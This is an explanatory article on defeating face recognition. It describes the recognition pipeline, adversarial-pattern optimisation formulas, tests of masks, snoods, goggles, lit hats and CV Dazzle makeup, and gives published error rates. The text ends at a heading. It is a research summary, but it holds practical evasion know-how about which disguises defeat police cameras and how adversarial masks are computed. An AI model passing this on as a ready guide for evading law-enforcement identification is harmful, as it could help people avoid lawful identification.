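# Protecting Oneself from AI Surveillance: Whether Masks, Makeup, Clothing and Altered Photos Work, and Whether They Are Legal

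## How automated recognition works and where a person can interfere

Face recognition software identifies a person by comparing their face in an image with stored faces. Police forces use it on street cameras and old recordings, border agencies use it to check travellers, some shops use it to spot suspected thieves, and many phones use it to unlock. Unlike a fingerprint reader, it works at a distance and without the person's cooperation. People who object to this have tried to defeat it by covering or painting their faces, wearing special glasses or patterned clothes, and altering photos before posting them. Some of these methods work against some systems, and using them is illegal in some places.

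A person on the street controls neither the camera nor the software. Each method of avoiding recognition interferes with only one stage of the processing, so its usefulness depends on what the system does with the recorded image.

### From the camera to a list of numbers

Suppose a camera above a shopping street records a woman walking past. The lens forms an image, the sensor turns it into pixels, and the camera's electronics adjust the colours and compress the video. If she is far away, in deep shadow or behind someone taller, the recording may contain no usable face, and no later step can recover one.

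Next, face detection software searches each frame for faces and draws a box around each one, without identifying anyone. *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026), a study of disguises worn past live cameras, lists changes in lighting, partial obstruction of the face and facial expression as reasons detection fails. A face that the detector misses is not processed further, which makes detection the cleanest stage to interfere with. However, the detector has to miss the face repeatedly, because a camera records many frames as a person walks past.

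Alignment then locates the eyes, nose and mouth and shifts the face into a standard position. A recognition model turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that the system can compare with other lists. Developers train the model to give similar embeddings for two pictures of one person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to hide identity in images, reports that researchers in this field most often try to defeat a model called ArcFace. It also describes a newer model, AdaFace, which adapts its training to the quality of the image. No single number in an embedding stands for the width of the nose or the colour of the eyes, so intuition is a poor guide to which features to hide.

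The system compares the new embedding with a gallery of stored, named faces. A police gallery of wanted people is called a watchlist. In most police uses, a person then reviews the result. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, states that in its new national service for searching stored images, the algorithm will only make suggestions and trained operators will make the decisions. A person in disguise therefore has to get past the reviewer as well as the software. An officer comparing two photographs can still recognise a woman in odd glasses, even if their pattern shifts her embedding. Human review also does not reliably protect people whom the software has wrongly matched. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition errors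 as of March 2026.

Camera systems can also follow people without using their faces. A person detector finds human bodies in an image without identifying them, and other software tracks those bodies by clothes, build or gait. This process is separate from face recognition, so hiding the face does not interrupt it.

### The matching rule

To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, many systems compute their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The system reports a match when the similarity reaches a threshold τ:

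$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}\ \ge\ \tau$$

In a simplified example, each embedding has three numbers. The watchlist holds the woman's embedding, (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a man's, (−0.6, 0, 0.8). The camera's picture of her bare face gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). These vectors all have length 1, so the similarity between two of them is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The picture scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 against her own record and −0.36 against the man's. With a threshold of 0.60, the system reports her as a match.

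The next day she wears something that changes her embedding to (0.6, 0, 0.8). Her own record now scores 0.48, and the system reports no match. Avoiding a correct match without trying to pass as a particular other person is called dodging. The man's record scores only 0.28, so a search that lists the closest faces in order, with no threshold, would still put her name first. But his score has risen from −0.36. An embedding that moves away from one face may move towards another, so a disguise can in principle produce a match with a stranger.

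Similarity scores are not probabilities, and every developer uses its own scale. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face recognition, stresses both points in its slides. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) also defines the two errors that a one-to-many search can make:

- The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people who *are* in the gallery that fail to return the right record at or above the threshold. For someone trying to dodge, a false negative is a success.
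- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are *not* in the gallery that return anybody at or above the threshold.

Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. Operators usually set the threshold to keep false alarms tolerable. This is harder with a larger gallery, because each passer-by has more chances to resemble someone in it. As long as false alarms are rare, a gallery ten times as large produces roughly ten times as many of them at the same threshold.

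*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), by the UK's National Physical Laboratory, shows how the match threshold affects live recognition software from the Israeli company Corsight. The software found 93.8% of the people on the watchlist at a threshold of 45 on Corsight's scale, and 83.1% at 63. With 18,000 faces on the list, raising the threshold from 45 to 63 cut the expected false alerts from 1 in 830 passers-by to fewer than 1 in 20,000. An operator can therefore lower the threshold to catch more people in disguise, but this also causes more false alerts, which affect some groups more than others. At 45, with a list of 180,000 faces, the software raised false alerts on 3.5% of passes by Black subjects and 0.12% of passes by white subjects. The laboratory found a similar disparity in software that British police use to search stored images.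 The technology news site DIGIT gives that software's false positive rates as 5.5% for Black, 4.0% for Asian and 0.04% for white subjects in a "limited set of circumstances".

### The same software in different uses

**One-to-one checks**, such as unlocking a phone or passing an automatic passport gate, compare a face with a single stored record. A phone's owner wants to be recognized, so has no reason to dodge the check. An attacker tries to pass as somebody else, and developers respond with checks for depth, skin texture or blinking. Much of the published research concerns this problem. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes field tests in which people wearing printed patterns tried to unlock phones or use a payment app. A pattern that succeeds in those tests may not work against a street camera.

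**Live face recognition** compares people's faces with a watchlist as they pass a camera. It has seconds to work, and in a crowd it may have to skip frames or faces to keep up. It reports a match when the similarity score reaches a threshold, so a disguise only has to keep the score below that. But the system can use many frames of the same person. When the National Physical Laboratory ran Corsight's software, it logged the highest-scoring match from each person's whole time on camera, so one good frame was enough.

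**Retrospective search** compares a face from a stored image or recording with a gallery after the event. The operator can choose the clearest frame and has time to look through a list of candidates. Police often run these searches without a threshold, so the software returns the closest faces in order and a person decides whether any of them match. The disguise in the example above would work against the live system but not against this one. British police also use a hybrid, in which an officer photographs someone with a phone and searches immediately. If reflections in the person's glasses spoil the picture, the officer can take another.

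**Search engines built on scraped photos** work like retrospective search, using a gallery of pictures copied from the web. Clearview AI sells such searches to police, and PimEyes offers them to the public. People can influence this gallery to some extent by altering photos before they post them, which is called cloaking. The similarity score depends on two embeddings, and cloaking aims to distort the stored one, while a mask changes only the one from the camera. But cloaking new photos doesn't affect unaltered ones that the company already holds, and wearing a mask in the street doesn't help if a stranger uploads an old holiday picture as the query.

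### How researchers compute an adversarial pattern

A scarf hides features. An adversarial pattern works differently: it is a pattern computed to make a model err, as opposed to one chosen by eye, and it can leave most of the face in view. Wang and colleagues describe the usual construction. Take a photo *x* of the wearer and a mask *M* that equals 1 where the printed object will sit (the frame of a pair of glasses, say) and 0 elsewhere. With *p* for the pattern, the altered picture is

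$$x_{adv}=(1-M)\cdot x+M\cdot p$$

The program starts with an arbitrary pattern *p*, such as plain grey. The model *f* turns the altered picture into an embedding, and the program measures how similar it is to the embedding of a reference photo of the same person. The program then calculates the gradient, which shows how to change the colour of each dot in the pattern to lower the similarity fastest. It changes every dot slightly in that direction and repeats these steps, typically hundreds of times or more. An attacker who wants to impersonate someone uses the same procedure to raise the similarity to that person's embedding instead.

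A pattern from this simple version tends to work on the exact picture that produced it but fail once printed. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, paper and plastic shine, and the wearer turns her head. The camera also alters the image. Wei and colleagues list lens distortion, sensor noise, white balance and video compression among the changes a pattern must withstand, and report that patterns computed without modelling such changes lose much of their effect after realistic capture. Software that removes noise from images may remove the remaining effect.

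The standard remedy is expectation over transformations. Instead of lowering the similarity for one picture, the program lowers its average over many simulated versions of the picture, each with a different angle, distance, brightness, blur or colour error:

$$p^{*}=\arg\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\cos\big(f(t(x_{adv})),\,f(x_{ref})\big)\Big]$$

In this formula *t* is one random combination of such changes, 𝒯 is the whole range from which the program draws them, and *x*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference photo. In practice the program draws a batch of *K* combinations at each step, averages the *K* similarities, and moves the pattern down the gradient of that average with a step of size η:

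$$p\ \leftarrow\ p-\eta\,\nabla_p\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(f(t_k(x_{adv})),\,f(x_{ref})\big)$$

Suppose one pattern lowers the similarity to 0.20 when the wearer faces the camera but leaves it at 0.80 from the left and right, while another gives 0.45 from all three angles. The second does better under the formula because its average is 0.45, against 0.60 for the first. It also stays below a threshold of 0.60 from every angle, although the first looks more impressive in a single photograph taken from the front.

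The method still has a weakness against live cameras because it minimises an average across simulated views, while a live system acts on the best frame it gets. A pattern that works very well on average can still fail in a single frame, taken at an angle the simulation seldom produced, and that frame can raise the alert. Laboratory tests can easily miss this because in many of them the wearer poses for a phone or webcam and the researchers run the pictures through a model.

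### Known models, unknown models and transfer

Calculating the gradient requires the model itself, including its internal values. Researchers usually have the model because they attack ones that anyone can download. A person who wants to avoid a police camera does not have the model the police use and probably does not know which version it is. With some commercial services, an attacker can instead submit pictures, read the scores and adjust the pattern by trial and error. The public cannot test pictures against a police watchlist this way.

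A person who does not know the model must rely on transfer, which means that a pattern computed on one model also works against another. Transfer occurs, probably because developers train their models on similar faces for similar purposes. Researchers try to improve it by computing one pattern against several models at once or by restricting the pattern to shapes that resemble natural facial features. Wang and colleagues nevertheless consider transfer to commercial and confidential systems an unsolved problem. They add that research on attacks tends to lag behind and concentrates on classic models. A high success rate in a paper may therefore have been measured on a known model that is several years old.

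For a member of the public, the most important property of a pattern is whether it works on models other than the one it was designed against. Someone with programming skills can compute a pattern for her own face on a free model and confirm at home that the model no longer recognises her. That is weak evidence that the pattern will work on a high-street camera, and she cannot tell whether the camera has matched her. Someone without those skills has to buy a ready-made pattern designed to work for every customer. Wang and colleagues note that such universal patterns are harder to compute and succeed less often than patterns made for one person. Recognition models also change, while the pattern on a printed garment stays fixed. Petrelli and colleagues repeated their tests between spring 2021 and summer 2024 and found that recognition improved over that period.

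A physical covering depends much less on transfer between models. When it hides someone's mouth, any model has to work from the rest of the face.

### How often systems find an undisguised face

A disguise's success rate is meaningful only when compared with how often the same system misses bare faces. On good photographs, that rate is now very low. In August 2026, the French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had placed first in all of NIST's one-to-many mugshot tests, including a search among 12 million people. It also reported over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry in matching visa photos with border photos. The announcement gives no absolute error rates. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, about 1 in 670, at a false positive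 rate of 1 in 1,000. The best systems of 2026 are presumably at least as good. These tests use mugshots, visa pictures and border photographs, for which most people stand still and face the camera.

Recognizing faces is harder on the street. In the summer of 2022, the National Physical Laboratory sent 405 recruits, mostly film extras and police cadets, through the crowds at five police deployments of live face recognition in London and Cardiff. It then ran the saved video through the version of NEC's software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. Mansfield (2023) reports in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* that, at the default threshold and with 10,000 faces on the watchlist, the system found 89% of the recruits as they passed. It would raise a false alert on about 1 in 6,000 other people, or roughly six on the busiest day, when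 about 38,000 people walked towards the cameras. Earlier versions of the software had found 72%, with a false alert for 1 in 1,000.

The days were sunny, and several recruits wore sunhats and sunglasses, so the 89% already reflects some use of both. The study did not test face masks. The system missed some people for reasons unrelated to their faces. It found only 83% of the under-20s, in part because taller people blocked the camera's view of shorter ones when the street was crowded.

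In retrospective search, the same software ranked the right person first among 178,400 stored images for every one of about 4,000 photographs, including selfies and casual outdoor shots. In thirteen of these searches, the correct match scored lower than the highest score for any two unrelated people in the whole test, typically because of reflections in glasses, frames across the eyes or shadows over them. Small obstructions around the eyes can therefore lower a score enough to miss a strict threshold without changing who comes first in a ranked list. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the police-style reference pictures were taken on the same day as the photographs they had to match, whereas a real custody photo may be years old.

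Later tests of Corsight's software make the live figure much less certain. On the 2022 video, it also found 89%, at a threshold of 55. At the same threshold, it found only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist in a University of Cambridge trial, part of a research programme that ran from January to June 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that 188 actors in this trial walked past cameras that police were operating from marked vans in Chelmsford. For the 2022 video, the National Physical Laboratory had told its recruits not to look down at their phones as they approached, and had again used same-day reference photos. Both conditions help the software, but it is unclear how much of the gap they explain.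 The Chelmsford figure comes from a working deployment and is probably the better guide to what a passer-by faces from a police van, at least with this product.

Essex Police resumed its use of live facial recognition in April 2026 after a pause. Corsight AI has since announced that 353,000 faces were scanned without a false match, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. That figure doesn't measure how many wanted people the system missed.

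These baselines matter when judging any claim that a disguise works. If a camera misses half of all bare faces, a person who gets past it in special glasses might have done so without them. A single miss also does little for someone who takes the same route every day. If each pass were independent, a system that finds 89% of people would miss the same person three times in a row about once in 750 attempts, and one that finds 50.7% would do so about once in eight. Real passes are not independent, since some faces repeatedly score low, but passing the camera regularly still makes recognition more likely.

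The table matches the main countermeasures to the steps they attack.

| Countermeasure | Step it attacks | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Looking down, turning away, staying behind others | Capture and face detection | Other frames and other cameras |
| Mask, scarf or goggles | Face detection and embedding; also human review | Any uncovered part of the face; body and gait |
| Makeup and face paint | Face detection or embedding | The shape of the face; body and gait |
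| Glasses with an adversarial pattern | Embedding | Human review; models to which the pattern does not transfer |
| Infrared lamps and projected light | Capture, and through it detection or embedding | Cameras that do not respond to that light |
| Patterned clothing | Usually the person detector | The face |
| Cloaked photos | Embedding of the stored picture | Clean photos already in the gallery |
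| Deletion from a database | Gallery | Copies in other databases |

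## Masks, scarves and goggles

A medical mask, or a scarf pulled over the nose, hides the mouth, chin, nostrils and most of the cheeks. It leaves the eyes, eyebrows, forehead and usually the bridge of the nose visible. Goggles do roughly the opposite. If the detector still finds a face, the recognition model computes the embedding from whatever is visible, including the covering.

The amount of skin a covering hides is a poor predictor of how well it works. The best software has still worked when masks covered about 70% of the face, while a pair of dusty safety goggles made a fairly recent model fail most of the time.

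### NIST's tests of medical masks

Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested 89 face recognition algorithms on masked faces. NIST already had the algorithms when mask-wearing spread in early 2020, and their developers had not expected such a test. It used 6.2 million photographs of a million people, taken from US immigration files. A program drew a mask onto each border-crossing photo, and the algorithm compared the result with an unmasked photo from an immigration application. This one-to-one check used a threshold that let through no more than 1 impostor in 100,000.

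The most accurate algorithms rejected 0.3% of genuine travellers without masks and about 5% of those wearing the mask that reached highest. Some others that failed on fewer than 1% of bare faces failed on 20% to 50% of masked ones. For the median algorithm, a mask worn below the nose multiplied the error rate by about 10, one at the usual height by 25, and one almost up to the eyes by 36. Wide masks caused about twice as many errors as rounder N95-type ones. Most algorithms also did worse with black masks than with light-blue ones, and Ngan and colleagues do not know why.

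Developers adapted to masks within months. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, November 2020) added results for 65 algorithms that NIST had received since mid-March. The median error rate on masked faces had fallen by about 25%, and a few developers had cut theirs by up to a factor of ten. The best products failed on 2.4% to 5% of masked faces, about the same rate as the best software on bare faces in mid-2017. Some algorithms that were accurate on bare faces still failed on 10% to 40% of masked ones.

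The best algorithms have become better at recognizing masked faces since 2020. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a page by a supplier whose own algorithm came third, gives NIST's results as of December 2023, after 263 submissions. At a threshold ten times stricter than in 2020, the best algorithm failed on only 0.60% of masked faces, though that was more than four times its 0.13% error rate on bare ones.

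These figures come from conditions that suit the software. The travellers were cooperating and mostly looking at the camera, and the masks were plain-coloured shapes added to photographs already taken. A real mask can also stop the camera from capturing an image. In one example from a 2020 US test of complete systems, a camera failed to capture an image in 6% of attempts with bare faces and 14% with masked ones, Biometric Update reports in *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*. NIST did not test goggles or other eye protection, or searches against a gallery.

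Ngan and colleagues note that a traveller rejected at a gate can usually try again with a better pose or in better light, but with a mask the second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first. This helps a person who wants to avoid recognition, because a system that misses a masked face once may keep missing it, whereas a bad angle lasts only a few frames.

### Searching for a masked face

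Finding a masked person among thousands is harder than confirming a claimed identity. *Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this for Chinese airport security, where many passengers still wear masks. It compared general-purpose versions of several common types of model with versions trained on a large collection of web photos in which 15% of the faces were masked.

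In one-to-one comparisons, with a threshold that allowed 1 false match in 10,000, a large general-purpose model recognised 80.9% of masked faces. Training on masked faces raised that to 90.1%, and raised a smaller model's rate from 65.1% to 85.0%. The large model's rate on bare faces barely changed, from 99.11% to 99.06%, so an operator has little reason not to use the mask-trained version.

Searching a larger gallery reduced accuracy much more when people wore masks. With 10,000 faces to search, the large mask-trained model ranked the right person first for 98.2% of bare faces and 89.6% of masked ones. With 100,000 faces, those figures fell to 96.1% and 80.2%. The visible part of a masked face contains less information, so more strangers resemble it closely enough to rank first. A human reviewer checking the top five results would recover many of the missed matches, since the right person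 was among them in 90.3% of the masked searches. Zhang and colleagues drew their training and test pictures from the same collection, which probably inflates the models' accuracy, and they have not yet tested the models on real airport images.

Software can also treat masked faces separately. Ngan and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a system could first detect whether someone is wearing a mask and then compare only the area around the eyes. *MGFace* (2026) describes a system that adds a small mask detector to an existing recognition model and uses the result to choose how to compare faces. On the widely used ArcFace model, the detector added only about 33,000 adjustable values to more than 25 million and correctly distinguished masked from bare faces 97.9% of the time.

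### From 120 ideas to seven disguises

All these tests concern ordinary medical masks. In a two-hour workshop, Petrelli and colleagues asked six professional product designers a broader question: "if I did not want to be recognised, what would I do?" The designers had no particular knowledge of how the software worked. They produced 120 ideas, which the researchers merged and narrowed to 50.

During the lockdown of spring 2021, the researchers made quick mock-ups of most of the 50 disguises and tried them on themselves with a laptop or external camera. They used two recognition models from DeepFace, a free software package, and counted a disguise as successful only if it defeated every combination of camera and model, which 19 did. Masks over the nose and mouth failed, as did false facial parts that left the eyes and the bridge of the nose in view. The coverings that worked hid both the eyes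 and the bridge of the nose, and the researchers concluded that these models relied little on the mouth and chin.

Seven disguises went forward to trials with volunteers:

- Three snoods, which are tubes of fabric that the wearer pulls up over the face. The researchers made them from tights and printed them with lines, blobs or crosses.
- Dusty safety goggles, which a researcher added after failing to unlock a phone while wearing a pair.
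- A straw "halo hat" with a ring of white lamps under the brim.
- A cap that throws moving coloured light on the face.
- Glasses with four points of light along the top of the frame.

The glasses and the cap were weaker than their early mock-ups. An early pair of glasses with ultraviolet lamps had worked in every light the researchers tried, but it was bulky and trailed wires, so they replaced the lamps with ordinary visible ones. They also gave up a projector that cast geometric shapes on the face. Petrelli and colleagues write that putting comfort first was, in hindsight, a mistake. The poor results of the glasses and the cap are therefore little evidence of how well stronger lamps would work.

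In the first trial, recognition depended heavily on the camera's position. Fourteen white participants walked through a hall with a camera high in one corner, along a corridor with a camera above a door, and up to a camera at face height, as at a passport gate. At the gate, both models correctly identified every bare-faced participant. In the hall, the better model's accuracy exceeded 70% only for bare faces and for people wearing the halo hat with its lamps off. The researchers therefore ran the main trial at the gate, where a disguise is least likely to work.

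Thirty-nine people took part in that trial in 2023: 22 white people from Europe and the Middle East, nine Indian people and eight Black people from Nigeria. Each walked towards the camera eleven times, once with a bare face and ten times in disguise, with the lit devices tested on and off. The gallery held one good frontal photo of each person, taken the same day. The software examined two frames per second, and the name it gave most often counted as its answer. The researchers ran all 429 clips through 54 configurations, combining six recognition models, three face detectors and three ways of measuring the distance between embeddings.

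For white participants, the best configuration for each disguise identified 100% of people with bare faces, 40% in goggles and 18% in the line-patterned snood. Selecting the best results afterwards overstates the software's accuracy, because an operator has to choose one configuration in advance, and quite a few of the 54 configurations recognised nobody in a snood.

In January 2024, the researchers repeated the test with three newer models, and most of the protection from the snoods disappeared. The best result for white participants rose from 18% to 76% in the line-patterned snood and from 33% to 90% in the one with blobs. The strongest new model, QMagFace, takes image quality into account, and its developers designed it for difficult poses and lighting. The newer software found the face under the fabric and could usually identify it, whereas the older software had often failed to find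 a face at all.

### The same disguises with a larger gallery

A system can pick the right person out of 39 with very little information, so Petrelli and colleagues added 3,000 strangers to the gallery and ran QMagFace again in a single fixed configuration. The table shows the share of participants it identified correctly.

| Disguise | White (22 people) | Indian (9) | Black (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
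| None | 95% | 100% | 88% |
| Snood with lines | 20% | 75% | 12% |
| Snood with blobs | 30% | 75% | 38% |
| Snood with crosses | 68% | 75% | 75% |
| Goggles | 24% | 11% | 12% |
| Halo hat, lit | 24% | 89% | 75% |
| Halo hat, unlit | 90% | 100% | 88% |
| Light-emitting glasses, on | 57% | 100% | 75% |
| Coloured-light cap, on | 65% | 100% | 75% |

The extra faces in the gallery barely affected the recognition of bare faces but made several disguises much more effective. For white participants, the same configuration identified 62% of people wearing the line-patterned snood when the gallery held 39 faces, but only 20% with the larger gallery. For goggles, the figure fell from 50% to 24%. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect with medical masks. A covering that looks weak in a small test may therefore work better against a real watchlist with thousands of names.

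Goggles were the only disguise that worked well in all three groups. That fits the early finding about the eyes and the bridge of the nose, but the dust on the lenses must have helped, and clean goggles might work much less well. The line-patterned snood defeated the software for most white and Black participants but not for most Indian ones. These differences are unreliable because the groups were so small. Among the eight Black participants, one person changes the result by over 12 percentage points.

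The lit halo hat cut recognition of white participants from 95% to 24%, but recognition of Black participants fell only from 88% to 75%, a drop of one person. A plausible explanation is that strong light from above washes out the nose and outline of a pale face, while on darker skin it can bring out features that the camera would otherwise record poorly. The software did no better at recognising Black participants with the lamps on than with bare faces, although Petrelli and colleagues write that the light made them easier to recognise. Lamps of this kind may still give Black wearers very little protection, even if they work for white wearers.

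These percentages depend on a majority vote, and a live system that raises an alert on its best frame could identify more people. With the line-patterned snood and the large gallery, the software found 345 faces in the white participants' clips and, by the study's count, correctly identified 74 of them, or about one in five. It is unknown whether those 74 would have scored above a police threshold.

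The disguises also caused the software to name the wrong person more often. In the 2023 trial, across all 54 configurations, it mistook bare-faced white participants for one bearded Indian man 55 times, and disguised white participants for him about 950 times. There were ten times as many disguised clips, so the rate rose by roughly 70%. In 2024 the person most often named by mistake was an Indian woman. Ngan and colleagues, however, found that medical masks usually lowered the rate of false matches slightly. They held the software to a strict threshold, while the 2023 trial counted whichever of 39 names came up most often. A disguised passer-by is therefore more likely to be mistaken for someone else when the operator uses a low threshold or a ranked list.

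Petrelli and colleagues used only open-source models, because they had promised their volunteers that no recording would leave their own machines. They expected commercial systems to perform better. Their participants walked alone towards a high-quality webcam. The study did not test whether a human reviewer could recognise anyone in a snood, or how well a mask and goggles work together. Wearing both would leave little more than the forehead visible and probably protects better than either alone, but it attracts attention and may be illegal where an anti-mask law applies.

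### Why one printed mask succeeded

Nose-and-mouth masks failed in Petrelli's laboratory, but in an earlier study, *Adversarial Mask* (2021), Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues found that a fabric mask of ordinary shape hid 29 of 30 wearers from a camera. The results differ because that mask was printed with an adversarial pattern.

Its computation extends expectation over transformations from a single wearer to a group. The program draws the mask onto photos of many people, using a three-dimensional model of each face so that the fabric follows the nose and cheeks. It then looks for the one pattern *p* that minimises

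$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta,x}\left[\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j\in J}\frac{\cos\big(f_j(R_\theta(p,x)),\,e_{j,x}\big)+1}{2}\right]+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(p)$$

Here *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*p*, *x*) is the photo *x* with the mask drawn on, where θ randomly changes the mask's position and appearance, and *e*<sub>j,x</sub> is the embedding that model *j* has stored for the person in the photo. The sum averages over a set *J* of one or more models. The last term, which has a small weight λ (0.1), keeps the pattern smooth by penalising sharp colour changes between neighbouring dots. Averaging over 100 people produces a universal pattern, which looks rather like the lower half of a man's face.

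Zolfi and colleagues then asked 15 men and 15 women to walk down a corridor past a network security camera seven times, once barefaced and once in each of six masks. The system counted someone as identified if it recognised them in at least 7 of 10 consecutive frames. To make it harder to evade recognition, the researchers had added artificially masked versions of each person's photos to the gallery.

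| Covering | Frames in which the system recognised the wearer |
|---|---|
| None | 74.8% |
| Plain blue medical mask | 53.0% |
| Mask with random coloured dots | 54.8% |
| Mask with a picture of a man's lower face | 30.9% |
| Mask with a picture of a woman's lower face | 28.4% |
| Adversarial mask, fabric | 5.7% |
| Adversarial mask, paper | 4.6% |

The system identified only one of the 30 people when they wore the adversarial fabric mask, but at least 25 when they wore each of the non-adversarial masks. Two of those non-adversarial masks carried pictures of real faces, and had cut the share of frames in which the wearer was recognised by more than half. The mask that failed in Petrelli's laboratory also carried a picture of a nose and mouth, so the two studies agree that such a picture does not protect the wearer, although a computed pattern in the same place can.

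The pattern's success depended on conditions that a member of the public cannot count on. Zolfi and colleagues computed it on the same model that ran in the corridor, a version of ArcFace. The pattern had a similar effect when they passed the corridor footage through other models. That is better evidence than most printed disguises have that a pattern works on models it wasn't computed on, but these were academic models of closely related design. In digital tests, a pattern computed on another model, MagFace, brought the average similarity down to 0.065 on MagFace but only to 0.255 on ArcFace. They tested no commercial system and none of the newer models that recognized people wearing Petrelli's snoods.

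An operator can also counter the mask without knowing its pattern. Zolfi and colleagues used software to paint a plain blue mask over the printed one in each frame before recognition. This raised the share of recognised frames from 5.7% to 57.3%, about the same as for someone in an ordinary blue mask. Since software now detects masks reliably, this step would not be difficult to add. Someone also pointed out to NIST that a person who always wears the same patterned mask becomes easier to pick out by the mask.

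### Reconstructing a covered face with AI

Generative AI can fill in the hidden part of a face with a realistic nose, mouth and jaw. In 2025, activists tried to name masked US immigration agents by having a program generate a complete face from a picture of the masked agent, then looking for similar faces in photographs online. The *Inclusive Review on Advances in Masked Human Face Recognition Technologies* (2025) recommends digital unmasking before recognition, on the grounds that it helps models cope with different degrees of covering.

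Digitally replacing a mask with generated skin helps face recognition, but only to a limited extent. A model trained mostly on bare faces may handle a masked face badly, and the replacement makes the image more like those it was trained on. However, the generator cannot recover the hidden part of the face, so it creates a lower face that fits the visible eyes and forehead, based on the faces in its training pictures. Many different chins fit the same eyes, so a second attempt may produce another one. The result will usually lack any scar, beard or unusual jaw under the mask.

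The blue-mask experiment illustrates this limit. Painting over the adversarial pattern removed the interference, but recognition returned only to the level of a plain mask, well below the 74.8% for bare faces. A more realistic replacement might have done somewhat better, but the only real information about identity would still have come from the upper face. A model trained on masked faces uses that same information without generating the covered part.

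The searches by Zhang and colleagues give a rough idea of how often a name obtained this way would be wrong. In a gallery of 100,000 people that always included the right person, even their best mask-trained model ranked someone else first in 16% of masked searches. A public face search engine covers far more people, but it may not include an agent who has posted few photos. It can still return someone who looks like the generated picture, and the resemblance may be striking because the generator has supplied ordinary features that many people share.

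A generated face is therefore useful only as a lead. To check a candidate, an investigator has to compare them with the parts of the face visible in the original image, then look for evidence that does not depend on the face, such as a name badge or proof that the person was there. A masked person's risk of being identified depends mainly on how clearly the camera recorded their eyes and brows.

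## Makeup and face paint

Makeup and face paint don't cover the face as a mask does, but they can change the look of the eyes, brows and bridge of the nose, which a medical mask leaves visible. Paint is cheap and needs no equipment. It also appeals to people in places that forbid masks, although heavy paint may count as concealment under some mask bans.

The best-known designs prevented face detection, but they stopped working when developers replaced the detector. Newer patterns are meant to change the embedding instead. In the most thorough test so far on real faces, the best of them made recognition fail in about one comparison in five.

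### CV Dazzle and the Viola-Jones detector

In 2010, the artist Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle, short for "computer vision dazzle", as a master's thesis at New York University. The name comes from the First World War practice of painting warships in clashing geometric shapes, which made their size and direction hard to judge. Harvey's models wore lopsided hairstyles and blocks of makeup that contrasted strongly with their skin. The designs targeted a single face detector, which Paul Viola and Michael Jones had published a few years earlier and which was then very widely used.

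*Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) explains how that detector works. It moves a small window across a greyscale picture, at many positions and sizes, and decides for each window whether it contains a face. The decision rests on comparisons between neighbouring rectangles. If *A* and *B* are two rectangles of the same size and *I* is the brightness of each pixel, the simplest comparison is

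$$v=\sum_{(x,y)\in A} I(x,y)\;-\sum_{(x,y)\in B} I(x,y)$$

A window of 24 by 24 pixels allows about 160,000 comparisons of this and similar kinds. Viola and Jones used 4,916 example faces, and many more pictures without faces, to select 6,060 useful comparisons and set a threshold for each. The first comparison their program selected checks whether the eye region is darker than the upper cheeks. Another checks whether the eyes are darker than the bridge of the nose.

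Suppose a woman's eye region has an average brightness of 80, on a scale from 0 to 255, and her cheeks average 150. The cheeks are brighter by 70, which passes a threshold of 30. If she paints her cheeks dark and lets a lock of pale hair fall over one eye, the averages become 110 for the eyes and 100 for the cheeks. The comparison then fails because the cheeks are no longer brighter than the eyes.

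One failed comparison doesn't necessarily hide a face. The detector groups its comparisons into stages, 38 of them in the original version, and adds up weighted results within each stage. But if the total for any stage is too low, the detector discards the window at once. This made it fast enough for the computers of the time, since most windows contain no face and need only a few sums. It also made the detector fragile. The share of faces that it finds is the product of the shares that pass each stage:

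$$D=\prod_{i=1}^{K} d_i$$

If a face must pass 20 stages to be detected, and each stage passes 99.5% of the bare faces that reach it, the detector finds about 90% of bare faces. If paint lowers the pass rate at every stage to 90%, the detector finds only about 12% of painted faces.

Harvey's *CV Dazzle* describes using a genetic algorithm, which improves candidates through repeated variation and selection, to find the images that the detector scored as most face-like. These images had dark, symmetrical eyes, a clear nose bridge and a shadow under the nose. The makeup then reversed those light and dark areas. Ordinary eye makeup tends to reinforce that pattern. DIS Magazine's *How to Hide from Machines*, published with some of the early looks, warned that eyeliner and dark eye shadow make a face easier to detect.

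Harvey tested photographs of five looks against four versions of the face detector included with OpenCV, a free software library. The three versions for faces seen from the front found no face in any photograph, and the fourth, for faces in profile, found a face in one. The photographs had the pose and lighting of a passport photo, and Harvey notes that overhead light would move the shadows and change the result. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether CV Dazzle would have hidden someone walking past a camera, even from the software of its day.

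### Why newer detectors find the same faces

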